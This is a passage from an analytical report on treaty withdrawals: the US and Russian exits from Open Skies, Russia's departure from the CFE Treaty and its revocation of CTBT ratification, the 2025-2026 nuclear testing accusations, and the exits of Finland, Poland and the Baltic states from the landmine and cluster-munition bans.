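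Pompeo announced the withdrawal on 21 May 2020 and said the United States might reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance. The offer was vague. When journalists asked Ford what Russia would have to do, he called it "a fact pattern we'll have to deal with when we encounter it", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. to Withdraw from Open Skies Treaty*. In a PBS interview, *U.S. points to Russian treaty violations as cause for American withdrawal*, Billingslea had to explain why the United States was leaving just as Russia had eased the Kaliningrad limit. He said that a "fundamental principle" was at stake and that countries must keep the treaties they sign.

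The US withdrawal took effect on 22 November 2020, before the next presidential term began. The administration met that schedule by ignoring a law that required it to give Congress 120 days' notice.

Twelve European foreign ministries said they shared the American concerns about Russia but regretted the decision to withdraw and still found the treaty "functioning and useful". Germany's foreign minister, Heiko Maas, urged the United States to reconsider, and said he and his French, Polish and British counterparts had repeatedly told Pompeo that Russia's conduct did not justify leaving. These governments had more to fear from Russian forces in Kaliningrad than the United States did, so their judgment is strong evidence that the flights still had value despite the violations.

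### Russia follows

Russia at first seemed likely to stay in the treaty. Its foreign ministry called the treaty useful to all members, and two Russian experts calculated that only 14 per cent of Russia's flights had been over the United States. In October 2020 the members agreed on quotas for 2021, and Russia shifted its flights over the United States to Europe.

But Russia objected that the United States could still get images of Russian territory from its allies, while Russia could no longer fly over the United States. In November Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov demanded written guarantees that the remaining members would not pass images to the United States and would allow flights over American bases in Europe. Sokov notes that the treaty already restricted the images to members, and that a further promise would not have stopped NATO allies from using ordinary intelligence channels to share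 what they had learned.

The members planned to discuss the demand on 25 January 2021. On 22 December 2020, Russia unexpectedly told them to accept it in legally binding form before 1 January, or it would begin to withdraw. Sixteen European members refused but offered to keep talking. By setting a deadline before the meeting, Russia gave up any chance it had of a compromise.

Russia announced on 15 January 2021 that it would begin withdrawing, but it moved slowly and said it might stop if Biden brought the United States back into the treaty. The lower house of parliament approved the exit on 19 May, Russia gave formal notice on 18 June, and its membership ended on 18 December. Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies* notes that almost a third of all flights had been over Russia and Belarus.

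The treaty continues without Russia and the United States, and the OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission* lists 32 members. In *MFA* (2025), from the Belarusian state news agency BelTA, a diplomat says the two exits cut the area open to flights by 80 per cent. Belarus has stayed in but has no observation aircraft, and the diplomat said Germany and Romania had refused to discuss leasing it one.

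### Why Biden did not return

Biden had condemned Trump's decision as a candidate, and he appointed supporters of the treaty to senior posts. Yet on 31 March 2021 the State Department told allies that rejoining a treaty Russia continued to violate would send the "wrong message". On 27 May it told Russia that the United States would not return. *Russia Officially Leaves Open Skies Treaty* (Rammer, 2021) reports that a spokesperson blamed Russia's failure to take any steps back towards compliance. The Kaliningrad flight had been such a step, although a very small one of five extra kilometres.

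Biden would also probably have needed a two-thirds Senate vote to rejoin, although Trump had left without asking the Senate. Lawyers discussed avoiding the vote, either by bypassing the Senate or by arguing that Trump's withdrawal had been illegal. Russia said it would not accept any special procedure to ease the Americans' return. By contrast, Biden could extend New START without a new Senate vote. While he was deciding whether to rejoin Open Skies, the Air Force was sending its two observation aircraft to a desert scrapyard.

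Sokov could not tell whether Biden was truly worried about the message rejoining would send or had decided that rejoining was not worth a Senate fight. Biden may have had both motives. Either way, Russia's violations gave him a reason to accept a withdrawal he had opposed.

### Lost interest or selective compliance?

Sokov, a researcher at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, blames the American exit on two decades of declining interest in arms control. Treaties require compromises, and a president has to use political capital to defend them at home. In his account, Bill Clinton made no serious effort to win Senate approval for the nuclear test ban treaty. George W. Bush preferred no limits on either side to limits on American forces. Barack Obama got New START through the Senate, then avoided further fights with its opponents.

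Obama's officials never formally charged Russia with violating Open Skies. But Sokov argues that they demanded Russia accept the American interpretation in every dispute, and let hostility to the treaty grow in Washington. In February 2015, Stewart told Congress that the treaty "was designed for a different era", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Russia's Open Skies Flights Prompt DIA "Concern"* (2015). In Sokov's view, Trump took an existing trend to its extreme.

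The United States officially blamed Russia for the American withdrawal. Pompeo said Russia acted as though it could "turn its obligations off and on at will". NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said Russia's "selective implementation" had undermined the treaty's contribution to security. The argument has some force, because observation flights reassure a neighbour only if they can reach the places it worries about, and Russia restricted flights over a heavily armed region and a major exercise. But the State Department acknowledged that the "vast majority" of missions took place without incident.

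Sokov is too forgiving of Russia, which kept the Kaliningrad limit for almost six years and eased it only after Trump had signalled that the United States would leave. He also says Russia could not give way on the status of Abkhazia and South Ossetia, but Russia's 2018 offer showed that it could open the corridor without changing its position on them. The change of president in 2017 explains the timing of the US exit in 2020 better than a long decline in interest does. Obama had faced the Kaliningrad and border disputes and stayed in the treaty, and Mattis had wanted new aircraft.

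Sokov's argument is more persuasive about what happened afterwards. Open Skies imposed little military burden on the United States, but many of its benefits went to European allies, who had no votes in the Senate, so the light burden did not protect the treaty.

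## Russia's exits from the CFE Treaty and the nuclear test ban, 2007–2023

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) limited Russia's forces, unlike the Open Skies Treaty, which only let European countries watch them. Russia left the CFE Treaty in three steps, starting in 2007 and ending on 7 November 2023, five days after it revoked its ratification of the nuclear test ban. In both disputes, Russia complained that it had ratified an agreement that the United States had not.

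### Equal limits for two blocs

Sixteen NATO countries and six members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed the CFE Treaty in November 1990, according to The Kyiv Independent's *NATO suspends European conventional armed forces treaty after Russia's withdrawal*. To make a large surprise attack in Europe impossible, the treaty set equal ceilings for the two blocs on five kinds of equipment that such an attack would need. The ceilings applied between the Atlantic and the Ural mountains. After the Soviet Union broke up, its successor states divided the Soviet share.

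| Equipment | Ceiling for each bloc | Russia's share from 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 6,400 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 11,480 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 6,415 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 3,450 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 890 |

The Soviet bloc had far more tanks and artillery than NATO, so it had more to give up. The Soviet Union reduced the amount by moving tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals before it signed. Even so, members had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 pieces of equipment by the end of 1995. They also exchanged data on their forces every year and accepted inspections at short notice. Extra "flank" limits restricted what Russia could keep around Leningrad and in the North Caucasus, to prevent it from shifting forces withdrawn from central Europe to the Norwegian or Turkish border.

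The Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991, before the CFE Treaty entered into force, but the treaty continued to count Poland and Hungary in the same group as Russia. Moscow's five former allies were entitled to 6,850 of the eastern group's 20,000 tanks, and by 2004 all of them, or their successor states, had joined NATO. The treaty was meant to create parity, but it then allowed NATO members 26,850 tanks in the treaty area, about four times Russia's 6,400. NATO members actually had far fewer than their limit, because most had cut their armies after the Cold War.

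### The adapted treaty

In Istanbul in November 1999, the members agreed on an adapted treaty as a remedy. It would replace the bloc ceilings with a limit for each country and a second limit on all the forces, national and foreign, stationed on its territory. It would also loosen the flank limits and let new countries join. The last change mattered to Russia because Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had never been parties. Once they entered NATO in 2004, the alliance could legally have stationed any number of tanks there.

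At the same summit Russia promised to withdraw its forces from Moldova and to close two of its bases in Georgia, with talks to follow on the others. The original treaty required a host country's consent to foreign troops, and neither government wanted the Russians to stay. NATO's members decided not to ratify the adapted treaty until Russia kept these promises. Russia ratified it in 2004 and argued that the promises were a separate political matter.

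By late 2007 Russia had done much of what it had promised. It had removed its tanks and other treaty-limited weapons from Moldova, and in November it handed over its last acknowledged base in Georgia. But more than a thousand Russian troops remained in Transnistria, a breakaway region of Moldova, and Georgia disputed Russia's claim to have closed a base in Abkhazia. NATO was delaying limits on all of Europe's armies over a small number of soldiers, but Georgia and Moldova were treaty members too, and by ratifying, NATO would have signaled to them that their consent could be ignored. The United States proposed that allies begin ratifying while Russia finished withdrawing, but the two sides had not agreed on this compromise when Russia and Georgia went to war in August 2008.

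### Three steps out

Putin announced in July 2007 that Russia would suspend its participation in the CFE Treaty, and the suspension took effect on 12 December. Russia stopped sending data and admitting inspectors, and said the treaty's ceilings no longer bound it. It complained about NATO's enlargement, planned American bases in Romania and Bulgaria, the failure to ratify the adapted version of the treaty, and the flank limits on its own territory.

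NATO's members kept observing the treaty for almost four years and continued to request inspections, which Russia refused. In November 2011 the United States and its allies stopped sending Russia their data and stopped accepting its inspectors, but kept applying the treaty among the other members. In March 2015, a year after it annexed Crimea, Russia also stopped attending the treaty's consultative group, calling the meetings pointless and costly. It asked Belarus to represent it there.

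Putin signed a law renouncing the CFE Treaty in May 2023. When the withdrawal took effect in November, the foreign ministry said the treaty had "become history for Russia once and for all", according to Time. Malay Mail's *Nato allies condemn Russia’s withdrawal from CFE treaty, will suspend its operation* (2023) reports that Moscow blamed the United States for undermining European security by enlarging NATO. Finland, which had never been a party to the treaty, had joined the alliance in April 2023.

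NATO announced the same day that the allies in the treaty would suspend it "for as long as necessary". They could resume it if Russia returned, which would have been harder after a withdrawal. In *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2023), Biden's adviser said the suspension would remove restrictions on planning, deployments and exercises that no longer applied to Russia.

The CFE Treaty had no provision for suspension and allowed a member only to withdraw, under a supreme-interests clause with 150 days' notice. Russia gave that notice in 2007 but suspended its participation instead of withdrawing, which let it keep its seat in the consultative group. The United States justified its own suspension in 2023 by a fundamental change of circumstances, although it had rejected a similar argument when Russia suspended New START nine months earlier. The two American positions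 are arguably consistent, because a state may not rely on a change caused by its own breach, and Russia had invaded Ukraine.

### Enlargement or freedom to move troops?

Russia's complaint about the numbers was accurate, but it is weak evidence that NATO posed a growing military threat. NATO's armies in Europe were shrinking in 2007. Its regular military presence in the Baltic states consisted of a few fighter aircraft, and it stationed no combat battalions there until 2017, after Russia had attacked Ukraine.

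Western governments suspected that Russia wanted to move its forces without limits or outside scrutiny. The timing partly supports this suspicion. Eight months after its suspension of the CFE Treaty took effect, Russia sent troops into Georgia from the North Caucasus, where the treaty's flank limits had applied. Russia had resented those limits since the 1990s, when it exceeded them during its wars in Chechnya.

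The CFE Treaty's ceilings alone would not have prevented the attack on Georgia or the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Russia's national limit allowed it thousands of tanks, more than enough to attack a single neighbour. Russia gained secrecy more than additional weapons by suspending the treaty, since inspectors could no longer visit its bases or check its figures.

Putin had approved the adapted treaty in 2004, so a change of leader cannot explain this exit. By 2007, however, Russia's relationship with the West had changed. Putin was also objecting to American plans for missile defences in Poland and the Czech Republic, and high oil prices had made Russia richer and more confident than it was when the ABM Treaty ended. NATO's refusal to ratify the adapted treaty gave him a legitimate grievance, but he also had less and less reason to stay in the treaty.

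### A test ban that 44 states must ratify

*Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert, 2025) distinguishes treaties between rivals, which work like contracts, from universal treaties, which are meant to set a standard for everyone. If a rival seriously violates a contract, leaving makes sense. Leaving a universal ban to punish a violator often makes matters worse, because it weakens the standard. NATO's suspension of the CFE Treaty fits the first case. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is universal, but Russia treated it as a contract with the United States.

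The CTBT bans all nuclear explosions, however small. The five nuclear powers that negotiated it understood this to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. They can still conduct "subcritical" experiments, in which explosives compress nuclear material without starting such a reaction.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until all 44 countries listed in its second annex ratify it. These countries took part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors. The rule was meant to bring in every country able to build a bomb, but it also gave each listed country a veto. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified.

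The United States was the first country to sign the test ban treaty, in September 1996. Republican leaders kept it in committee for two years, then scheduled a vote at short notice once they knew they could defeat it. President Clinton and 62 senators asked for a delay. On 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against. Approval needed 67 votes, and only four Republicans voted for it.

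Opponents argued that other countries could hide small explosions, and that the United States might one day need to test its ageing warheads to be sure they worked. Supporters replied that the country had carried out more than 1,000 tests, more than anyone else, and could maintain its weapons with computer models and laboratory experiments, so a worldwide ban would preserve an American advantage. Partisan hostility to Clinton, whom the Senate had tried and acquitted eight months earlier, made a compromise harder. No later president asked the Senate to vote again.

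### Russia mirrors the United States

Russia ratified the CTBT on 27 May 2000, twenty days after Putin's first inauguration. On 5 October 2023, Putin suggested revoking that ratification to "mirror" the American position. The lower house of parliament passed the final version of the bill on 18 October by 415 votes to none, according to Malay Mail's *Russian Duma passes law to scrap ratification of nuclear test ban treaty* (2023). *Russia 'Deratifies' Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Kuramitsu, 2023) reports that the upper house approved it a week later by 156 to none, and that Putin signed it on 2 November.

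Little changed in practice, because Russia kept its signature and the limited duty that comes with it. According to *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* (Floyd, 2023), Russia also promised to stay in the organisation preparing to run the treaty, keep its monitoring stations working and share their data. Kuramitsu counts 30 such stations. Russian officials said Russia would test only if the United States tested first.

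The clearest loss was diplomatic. The United Nations' *Statement attributable to the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General* (2023) notes that Russia had been a leader in the effort to bring the test ban treaty into force. The number of ratifications still needed for it to take effect also rose from eight to nine.

The war in Ukraine explains the timing of Russia's revocation better than Putin's stated reason, which was that the United States had not ratified the test ban. That was true, but the Senate had rejected the treaty seven months before Putin ratified it, so he had knowingly accepted the imbalance for 23 years. By October 2023 the United States was arming Ukraine, and Putin had already suspended New START. Revoking the ratification let him alarm Western governments with almost no military disadvantage to Russia.

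If the United States had ratified the test ban, Putin would have lost his argument for revoking Russia's ratification, though perhaps not his motive, since Russia suspended New START even though both countries had ratified it. Washington would also have had more standing to object when the State Department said Russia was endangering the norm against testing. Russia had been able to make a similar complaint about START II and the adapted CFE Treaty, because it ratified both and the United States did not complete ratification of either. A country that leaves an agreement unratified for years may keep to its terms, as the United States did by not testing, and still give its rival a respectable reason to reduce its own commitment.

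### Accusations of secret tests

No country has openly carried out a nuclear explosion since North Korea did in September 2017. But on 30 October 2025, President Trump announced that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear whether he meant explosive tests. Russia had just tested its nuclear-powered cruise missile and underwater drone without a nuclear explosion, and the Energy Department, not the Pentagon, is responsible for American explosive tests. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said three days later that the planned tests would not include nuclear explosions. In a television interview quoted in TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*, Trump said that Russia and China were testing underground and that the United States would test too.

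On 5 November Putin told officials to study preparations for resuming nuclear tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper*. His defence minister recommended starting the preparations at once at Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic test site. Activity there is hard to interpret because Russia also uses the islands for missile tests. The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) linked the arrival of two measurement aircraft in August 2026 to the nuclear-powered missile.

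The United States made its most specific allegation in February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of a secret nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and of preparing others with yields of hundreds of tons of TNT (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). China called the charge groundless and a pretext for American testing.

DiNanno said China had hidden its tests by "decoupling", which means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to weaken the shock wave. A 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences estimated that a cavity in hard rock could reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. A 300-ton explosion would then look like one of 7.5 to 15 tons. The treaty's monitoring network can reliably detect explosions of about 500 tons or more, although it can detect smaller ones at known test sites, where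 analysts have recordings of earlier explosions for comparison.

The network recorded two very small events twelve seconds apart on the day in question, but Floyd, who heads the treaty organisation, said the data could not establish their cause. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found a signal that could fit an explosion or an earthquake, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. The accusation therefore rests mainly on American intelligence that nobody outside government can check. Washington also says that Russia has carried out very small tests, which Russia denies.

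Inspectors could search a suspected test site only if the test ban treaty were in force. US senators rejected the treaty in 1999 partly because they thought it unverifiable, and the American refusal to ratify has since helped keep these inspections, its strongest means of verification, out of use. Eight other countries would also have to ratify the treaty before it took effect, and 30 of the 51 members of its executive council would have to approve each inspection. Floyd told the Russian newspaper Kommersant in November 2026 that about 250 experts, including Russians, were practising such an inspection in Namibia.

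The United States has hardened its attitude to the treaty. Before a presentation in October 2026, the US mission to the United Nations called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). In *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, replied that a Chinese test in 2020 would not justify an American test, which would probably lead other countries to test too. China might gain most from renewed testing, since it has conducted only 45 known tests.

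Washington has also looked for ways to settle the dispute. In May 2026 the United States, Britain and France proposed talks on better monitoring of test sites. American and Chinese officials have discussed the alleged test in private, though China denied a report that it had offered reciprocal visits to weapons laboratories. On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps towards limits on nuclear arsenals. On 15 November, according to the news channel Moscow 24, the Russian envoy Mikhail Ulyanov said that nuclear testing might resume somewhere in the world, and that Russia would respond if it did.

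## Landmine and cluster munition bans: the exits of Russia's neighbours, 2025–2026

Russia, China and the United States never joined the treaties that ban anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. In March 2025 Lithuania left the cluster munition ban. Over the following year Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland left the landmine ban, because they feared a Russian attack and did not want to face one without weapons that Russia was free to use.

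### What the two treaties ban

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 covers mines that explode when a person steps on them, touches them or comes near. Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer such mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined land. They cannot exempt themselves from any part of the treaty when they join. The treaty still allows mines designed to destroy vehicles, and devices that a soldier sets off by remote control after seeing the target.

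The Convention on Cluster Munitions, signed in Oslo in 2008, bans cluster bombs, shells and rockets. These weapons scatter small explosives, some of which fail to go off when they land and can kill people for years afterwards, as landmines do. The treaty gives members eight years to destroy their stocks. It exempts weapons that release fewer than ten explosives, provided each one can find a single target and disable itself if it fails to go off.

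Both treaties came about because talks that included the major military powers had achieved little. United Nations negotiations on limiting mines needed the consent of every participant, including the states that used mines most. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes how Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, bypassed those negotiations in October 1996 by inviting governments to return to Ottawa fourteen months later and sign a complete ban. 122 countries signed in December 1997. The treaty needed ratification by any 40 states and took effect in March 1999. Norway used the same method a decade later for cluster munitions.

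The landmine ban took effect quickly and allowed no exceptions because its supporters were willing to go ahead without the major powers. The nuclear test ban, by contrast, cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it. The United States took part in the final landmine negotiations in September 1997 and asked for exceptions, but withdrew when the other governments refused. Countries that joined the ban accepted that some of their potential enemies would keep their mines.

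For two decades this looked like a good bargain. According to Global Rift, 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and the number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. The ban also influenced some governments that stayed out. The United States refused to join because it wanted mines to defend South Korea. Yet the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* notes that the United States made no new ones, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and paid more than any other country for clearing mines. It gave no banned mines to anyone until 2024, when it sent some to Ukraine.

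### Six exits in twelve months

Lithuania became the first country to leave either treaty when it withdrew from the cluster munition ban. Estonia, Latvia, Poland and Finland had never joined that ban, so the withdrawal left all five countries outside it. On 18 March 2025, twelve days after the withdrawal took effect, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the landmine ban. They said their armed forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland announced the same plan two weeks later.

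The table shows votes for and against but not abstentions. The notice dates for the landmine ban come from Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025).

| Country | Treaty | Vote in parliament | Formal notice | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 103–1 (18 July 2024) | 6 Sept 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Latvia | Landmines | 66–14 (16 April 2025) | 27 June 2025 | 27 Dec 2025 |
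| Lithuania | Landmines | 107–0 (8 May 2025) | 27 June 2025 | 27 Dec 2025 |
| Estonia | Landmines | 81–1 (4 June 2025) | 27 June 2025 | 27 Dec 2025 |
| Finland | Landmines | 157–18 (19 June 2025) | 10 July 2025 | 10 Jan 2026 |
| Poland | Landmines | 413–15 in the lower house (25 June 2025) | 20 Aug 2025 | 20 Feb 2026 |

By early December 2026 no other country had followed. The Marshall Islands, Tonga and Lebanon had joined the landmine ban in the meantime, which left it with 162 members.

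Finland has the most detailed plans for new mines. Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026) reports that the armed forces want to buy a million mines for about 100 million euros. Some would be tubes that soldiers fix to a tree and connect to a tripwire, and others would explode when stepped on. Finland had both kinds before it joined the ban in 2012 and destroyed more than a million mines.

The ban makes the mines harder to buy, since most of Finland's usual suppliers are in countries that still observe it. Colonel Riku Mikkonen, the army's inspector of engineers, said that about half a dozen Finnish companies could make them, and that the Baltic states and Poland might be interested in buying some. The Dominican Republic Post's *Finland seeking one million land mines as it eyes Russian threat* (2026), which carries an Al Jazeera report, says Finland aims to sign contracts by the end of 2027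 and start production by 2028. Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI says that Finland’s mine reintroduction creates legal hurdles for Swedish forces* (2026) gives the end of 2027 as the expected date for full mine capability. That date looks optimistic unless Finland buys its first mines abroad, which Mikkonen has not ruled out.

Poland was consulting manufacturers by July 2026, and GeekWeek's *Miny przeciwpiechotne wracają. Firma z Bydgoszczy chce ich produkować miliony* reports that one of them, BELMA, hopes to make millions of anti-personnel mines. Lithuania also plans to produce mines, according to the Arms Control Association. Estonia's defence minister said in March 2025 that his country had no plans to develop, stockpile or use anti-personnel mines.

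None of the five seems to have laid mines so far. According to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), the campaigners' annual report, the Landmine Monitor, found that the governments of Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran had used them recently. Mikkonen said that Finland would lay no live mines in peacetime and train with harmless copies.

### The military case

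The five countries have long borders and, apart from Poland, small populations. Finland alone shares about 1,340 kilometres of border with Russia. An army drawn from a small population cannot keep soldiers along the whole of such a border, so its commanders want obstacles that delay an attacker until troops arrive.

A minefield rarely stops an army for good, but it forces the attacker either to clear a path, which takes time and bunches vehicles together, or to go around, possibly into an area where the defender has already aimed its artillery. Anti-vehicle mines have some of this effect on their own, but engineers on foot can lift them by hand. Laying anti-personnel mines among them makes that slower and more dangerous.

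The fighting in Ukraine strengthened the argument. Russia has often attacked with small groups of infantry, on foot or on motorcycles, who are too light to set off most anti-vehicle mines. Finland's chief of defence, Janne Jaakkola, cited these attacks in November 2024 when he called for a debate on bringing mines back. Mikkonen told the Finnish news agency STT, in a report carried by Demokraatti, that Ukrainian accounts of mines and their effects were one reason for leaving the treaty. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a study of the Finnish decision by the Swedish defence research agency FOI, gives most weight to Finland's new assessment of how Russia fights.

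In the summer of 2023, Ukraine's counteroffensive in the south stalled in deep Russian minefields, and Ukrainian units that had trained to advance in armoured vehicles ended up clearing lanes on foot. This is the best recent evidence that mines matter in a large war. However, it does not show how much anti-personnel mines, the banned type, contributed, because Russia combined them with anti-vehicle mines, artillery, helicopters and drones.

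Mines are also cheap. Finland's budget works out at about 100 euros each. An army would concentrate them on the most likely attack routes. If it laid a million mines along 200 kilometres, each kilometre would have 5,000 mines, costing half a million euros, far less than a single modern tank. Spread evenly along the whole border, they would come to roughly 750 per kilometre, costing 75,000 euros. These sums leave out the cost of laying, guarding and removing the mines. Clearing one mine costs 300 to 1,000 dollars, according to a long-standing United Nations estimate, so removal could cost several times as much as purchase.

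Lithuania made a similar case for cluster munitions, which can hit scattered infantry and vehicles with fewer shells than ordinary artillery. Russia was using them in Ukraine, and Lithuania's government saw no sense in giving up a weapon that its most likely enemy had kept. Ukraine, which had never joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, had also used them, including shells that the United States began supplying in 2023.

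### The case against

Opponents of the withdrawals first point to the victims. The Landmine Monitor counted 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025 by mines and other leftover explosives, the most in five years, and about 84 per cent were civilians. UN News (2025) reported that civilians made up 90 per cent of casualties in 2024, and children almost half. According to Global Rift, Ukraine's national mine action platform estimated in February 2026 that explosives might contaminate about 132,000 square kilometres, almost a quarter of the country.

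These figures show how dangerous mines are to civilians, but they are a rough guide to the harm Finnish or Polish mines would do. They include casualties from shells, bombs and anti-vehicle mines, which the Ottawa Convention does not ban. Half of the casualties in 2025 were in Myanmar and Syria, where armies and militias laid mines for years, often without mapping them. Mikkonen said Finland would know where its mines were and could remove them after a war. All five countries remain in an older UN agreement on mines, which requires them to record minefields and to fence and guard most long-lasting ones.

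Still, maps help less once an army has lost the ground or had to lay mines in a hurry. Floods and frost can move mines, and an enemy leaves no map of the ones it laid. Finland's worst mine accidents happened after the Second World War in Lapland, where retreating German troops had mined roads and villages.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, disputes the military value of anti-personnel mines. In 1996 it published a study in which a retired British brigadier examined 26 conflicts since 1940 and found little evidence that the mines had decided any of them. Serving and retired officers from 19 countries endorsed his conclusions. He also noted that mines need constant watching and often kill the soldiers who laid them.

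This evidence predates the war in Ukraine, and it doesn't quite address Finland's reason for wanting mines, which is to delay an attack by hours or days rather than to win a war. Such a delay could matter a great deal without deciding the conflict. Drones have also changed how useful mines are, but it is hard to say whether they have made them more or less so. Drones can find and destroy some mines, and they can attack people on foot, which reduces the need for mines. But soldiers stuck in a minefield are easy targets for drones. The governments have published no comparison of mines with the legal alternatives, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ban was weakening these countries' defences.

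The other main objection is about precedent. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, regretted Finland's decision and argued that if countries like his weakened their commitment, warring parties elsewhere would find it easier to use mines again, because the stigma would fade. The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025) reports the same worry from Yeshua Moser-Puangsuwan, who co-wrote the Landmine Monitor and says that a few states' actions "concretely threaten the continued health of the convention".

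Finland replied that it still supported the treaty's humanitarian aims and had left only because of its own defence needs, according to a statement in the Counter-IED Report. The ban gained much of its influence by treating mines as unacceptable for everyone. A careful democracy could probably use them with less harm than most armies do, but a government that says mines are safe in its own hands makes it easier for others to claim the same.

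Norway's choice does not prove that Finland did not need mines. Norway's border with Russia is about 200 kilometres long, a seventh the length of Finland's, and lies in the far north, away from most of its people. Norway had also led the campaign for both bans, so it had more reputation to lose by leaving them.

The exits have complicated military cooperation with allies that stayed in the treaty. It forbids members to help anyone else do what it bans, and Sweden interprets this strictly. FOI warns, according to Nordic Defence Sector, that Swedish troops in NATO's force in Finland could not plan or take part in operations that involve Finnish mines, and that individual soldiers could face legal risks. Sweden and Finland, which have some of the closest military ties in the alliance, now need to agree before a crisis on what each country's troops may do near a minefield.

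### Ukraine and the rule against leaving in wartime

A country can leave the Ottawa Convention by giving six months' notice and fully explaining its reasons, but if it is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it remains bound until the conflict is over. The cluster munition ban has the same rule. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has a similar one, but the NPT and the nuclear test ban do not.

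The drafters intended the rule to stop governments from giving up mines in peacetime and then leaving the treaty as soon as a war made mines useful. But it also meant that the five countries could no longer leave lawfully if they waited until Russia attacked. A government that thought war was possible within a few years therefore had a reason to leave early, before it knew whether it would need mines. Without the rule, some of the five might have stayed and kept the option of leaving later.

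Ukraine, which had joined the treaty in 2006, was already at war when President Volodymyr Zelensky announced on 29 June 2025 that it would leave. Under the treaty, the withdrawal could not have taken effect until the fighting ended, when Ukraine would have had much less use for the mines. In July, Ukraine instead notified the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty for the duration of the war.

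The Ottawa Convention has no provision for suspension, and *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, 2025) calls Ukraine's attempt to suspend the treaty unlawful. Canada and the United Nations also rejected the attempt. The monitoring group Mine Action Review described both the attempted suspension and Ukraine's use of mines as grave breaches, according to *Clearing the mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations*.

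The objections are strong. Ukraine could appeal to a fundamental change of circumstances, as Russia did over New START, but that argument requires a change the parties did not foresee. The states that negotiated the landmine ban foresaw war, because they wrote a rule for it. If a member could suspend the treaty whenever it was fighting, the rule would have no effect, and the ban would apply mainly to countries with no reason to use mines.

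Ukraine's moral case for suspending the mine ban is stronger than its legal one. Its foreign ministry said that Russia had used mines extensively since 2014, and that their mass use since 2022 had given "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". Nobody seriously disputes this. The wartime rule was most burdensome for a member under attack from a country that had never accepted the ban. But Ukraine had already fallen short of its obligations before the suspension. Researchers found evidence that its forces had used banned mines near Izium in 2022. It had also missed a 2010 deadline for destroying its stockpile, and still held much of it.

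The objections have had little practical effect. The other members still consider Ukraine a party, and it continues to use mines. Few European governments want to penalise a country they are arming and financing.

### A threat from outside the treaty

The five neighbours' exits fit the explanation of a changed threat better than any others since 2001. None of the five accused another member of cheating. They gave notice, explained their reasons and observed the treaty until the six-month notice period ended. They also had good records of compliance. Finland and Poland had each destroyed about a million mines, although both had hesitated for years before joining the treaty in 2012.

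Domestic politics explains little about these exits. Lithuania's parliament voted to leave the cluster munition ban under a conservative-led government and the landmine ban under one led by Social Democrats. In Poland, the governing coalition and the main opposition party both supported leaving the landmine ban, though they agree on very little else. No leader had to campaign against these treaties to win office, whereas Trump had campaigned against the Iran deal. A change of government is therefore unlikely to bring these countries back while Russia still looks dangerous.

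The five stayed in the landmine ban after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2014, and for three years after it invaded again in 2022. They waited partly because it took time to see how Russia's infantry fought and what mines did to them. FOI also points to political changes in the United States and Finland, and to Finland's demography and economy. In early March 2025 the Trump administration paused military aid to Ukraine, and two weeks later the four defence ministers made their recommendation. Doubts about American protection probably hastened the decision but did not start it, because Lithuania had voted on cluster munitions and Jaakkola had spoken about mines before Trump returned to office.

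The five states' actions after leaving mostly support their stated reasons. Finland and Poland began looking for manufacturers within months, which suggests that the ban had kept them from acquiring mines. The evidence is weaker for Estonia, which left without any plan to acquire them. It may have wanted the option of doing so later, or to avoid being the only country in the region still bound. The five states coordinated their decisions, so the exits are closer to one regional judgment about Russia than to five separate ones. The wider statistical record is needed to judge whether exits usually spread this way.

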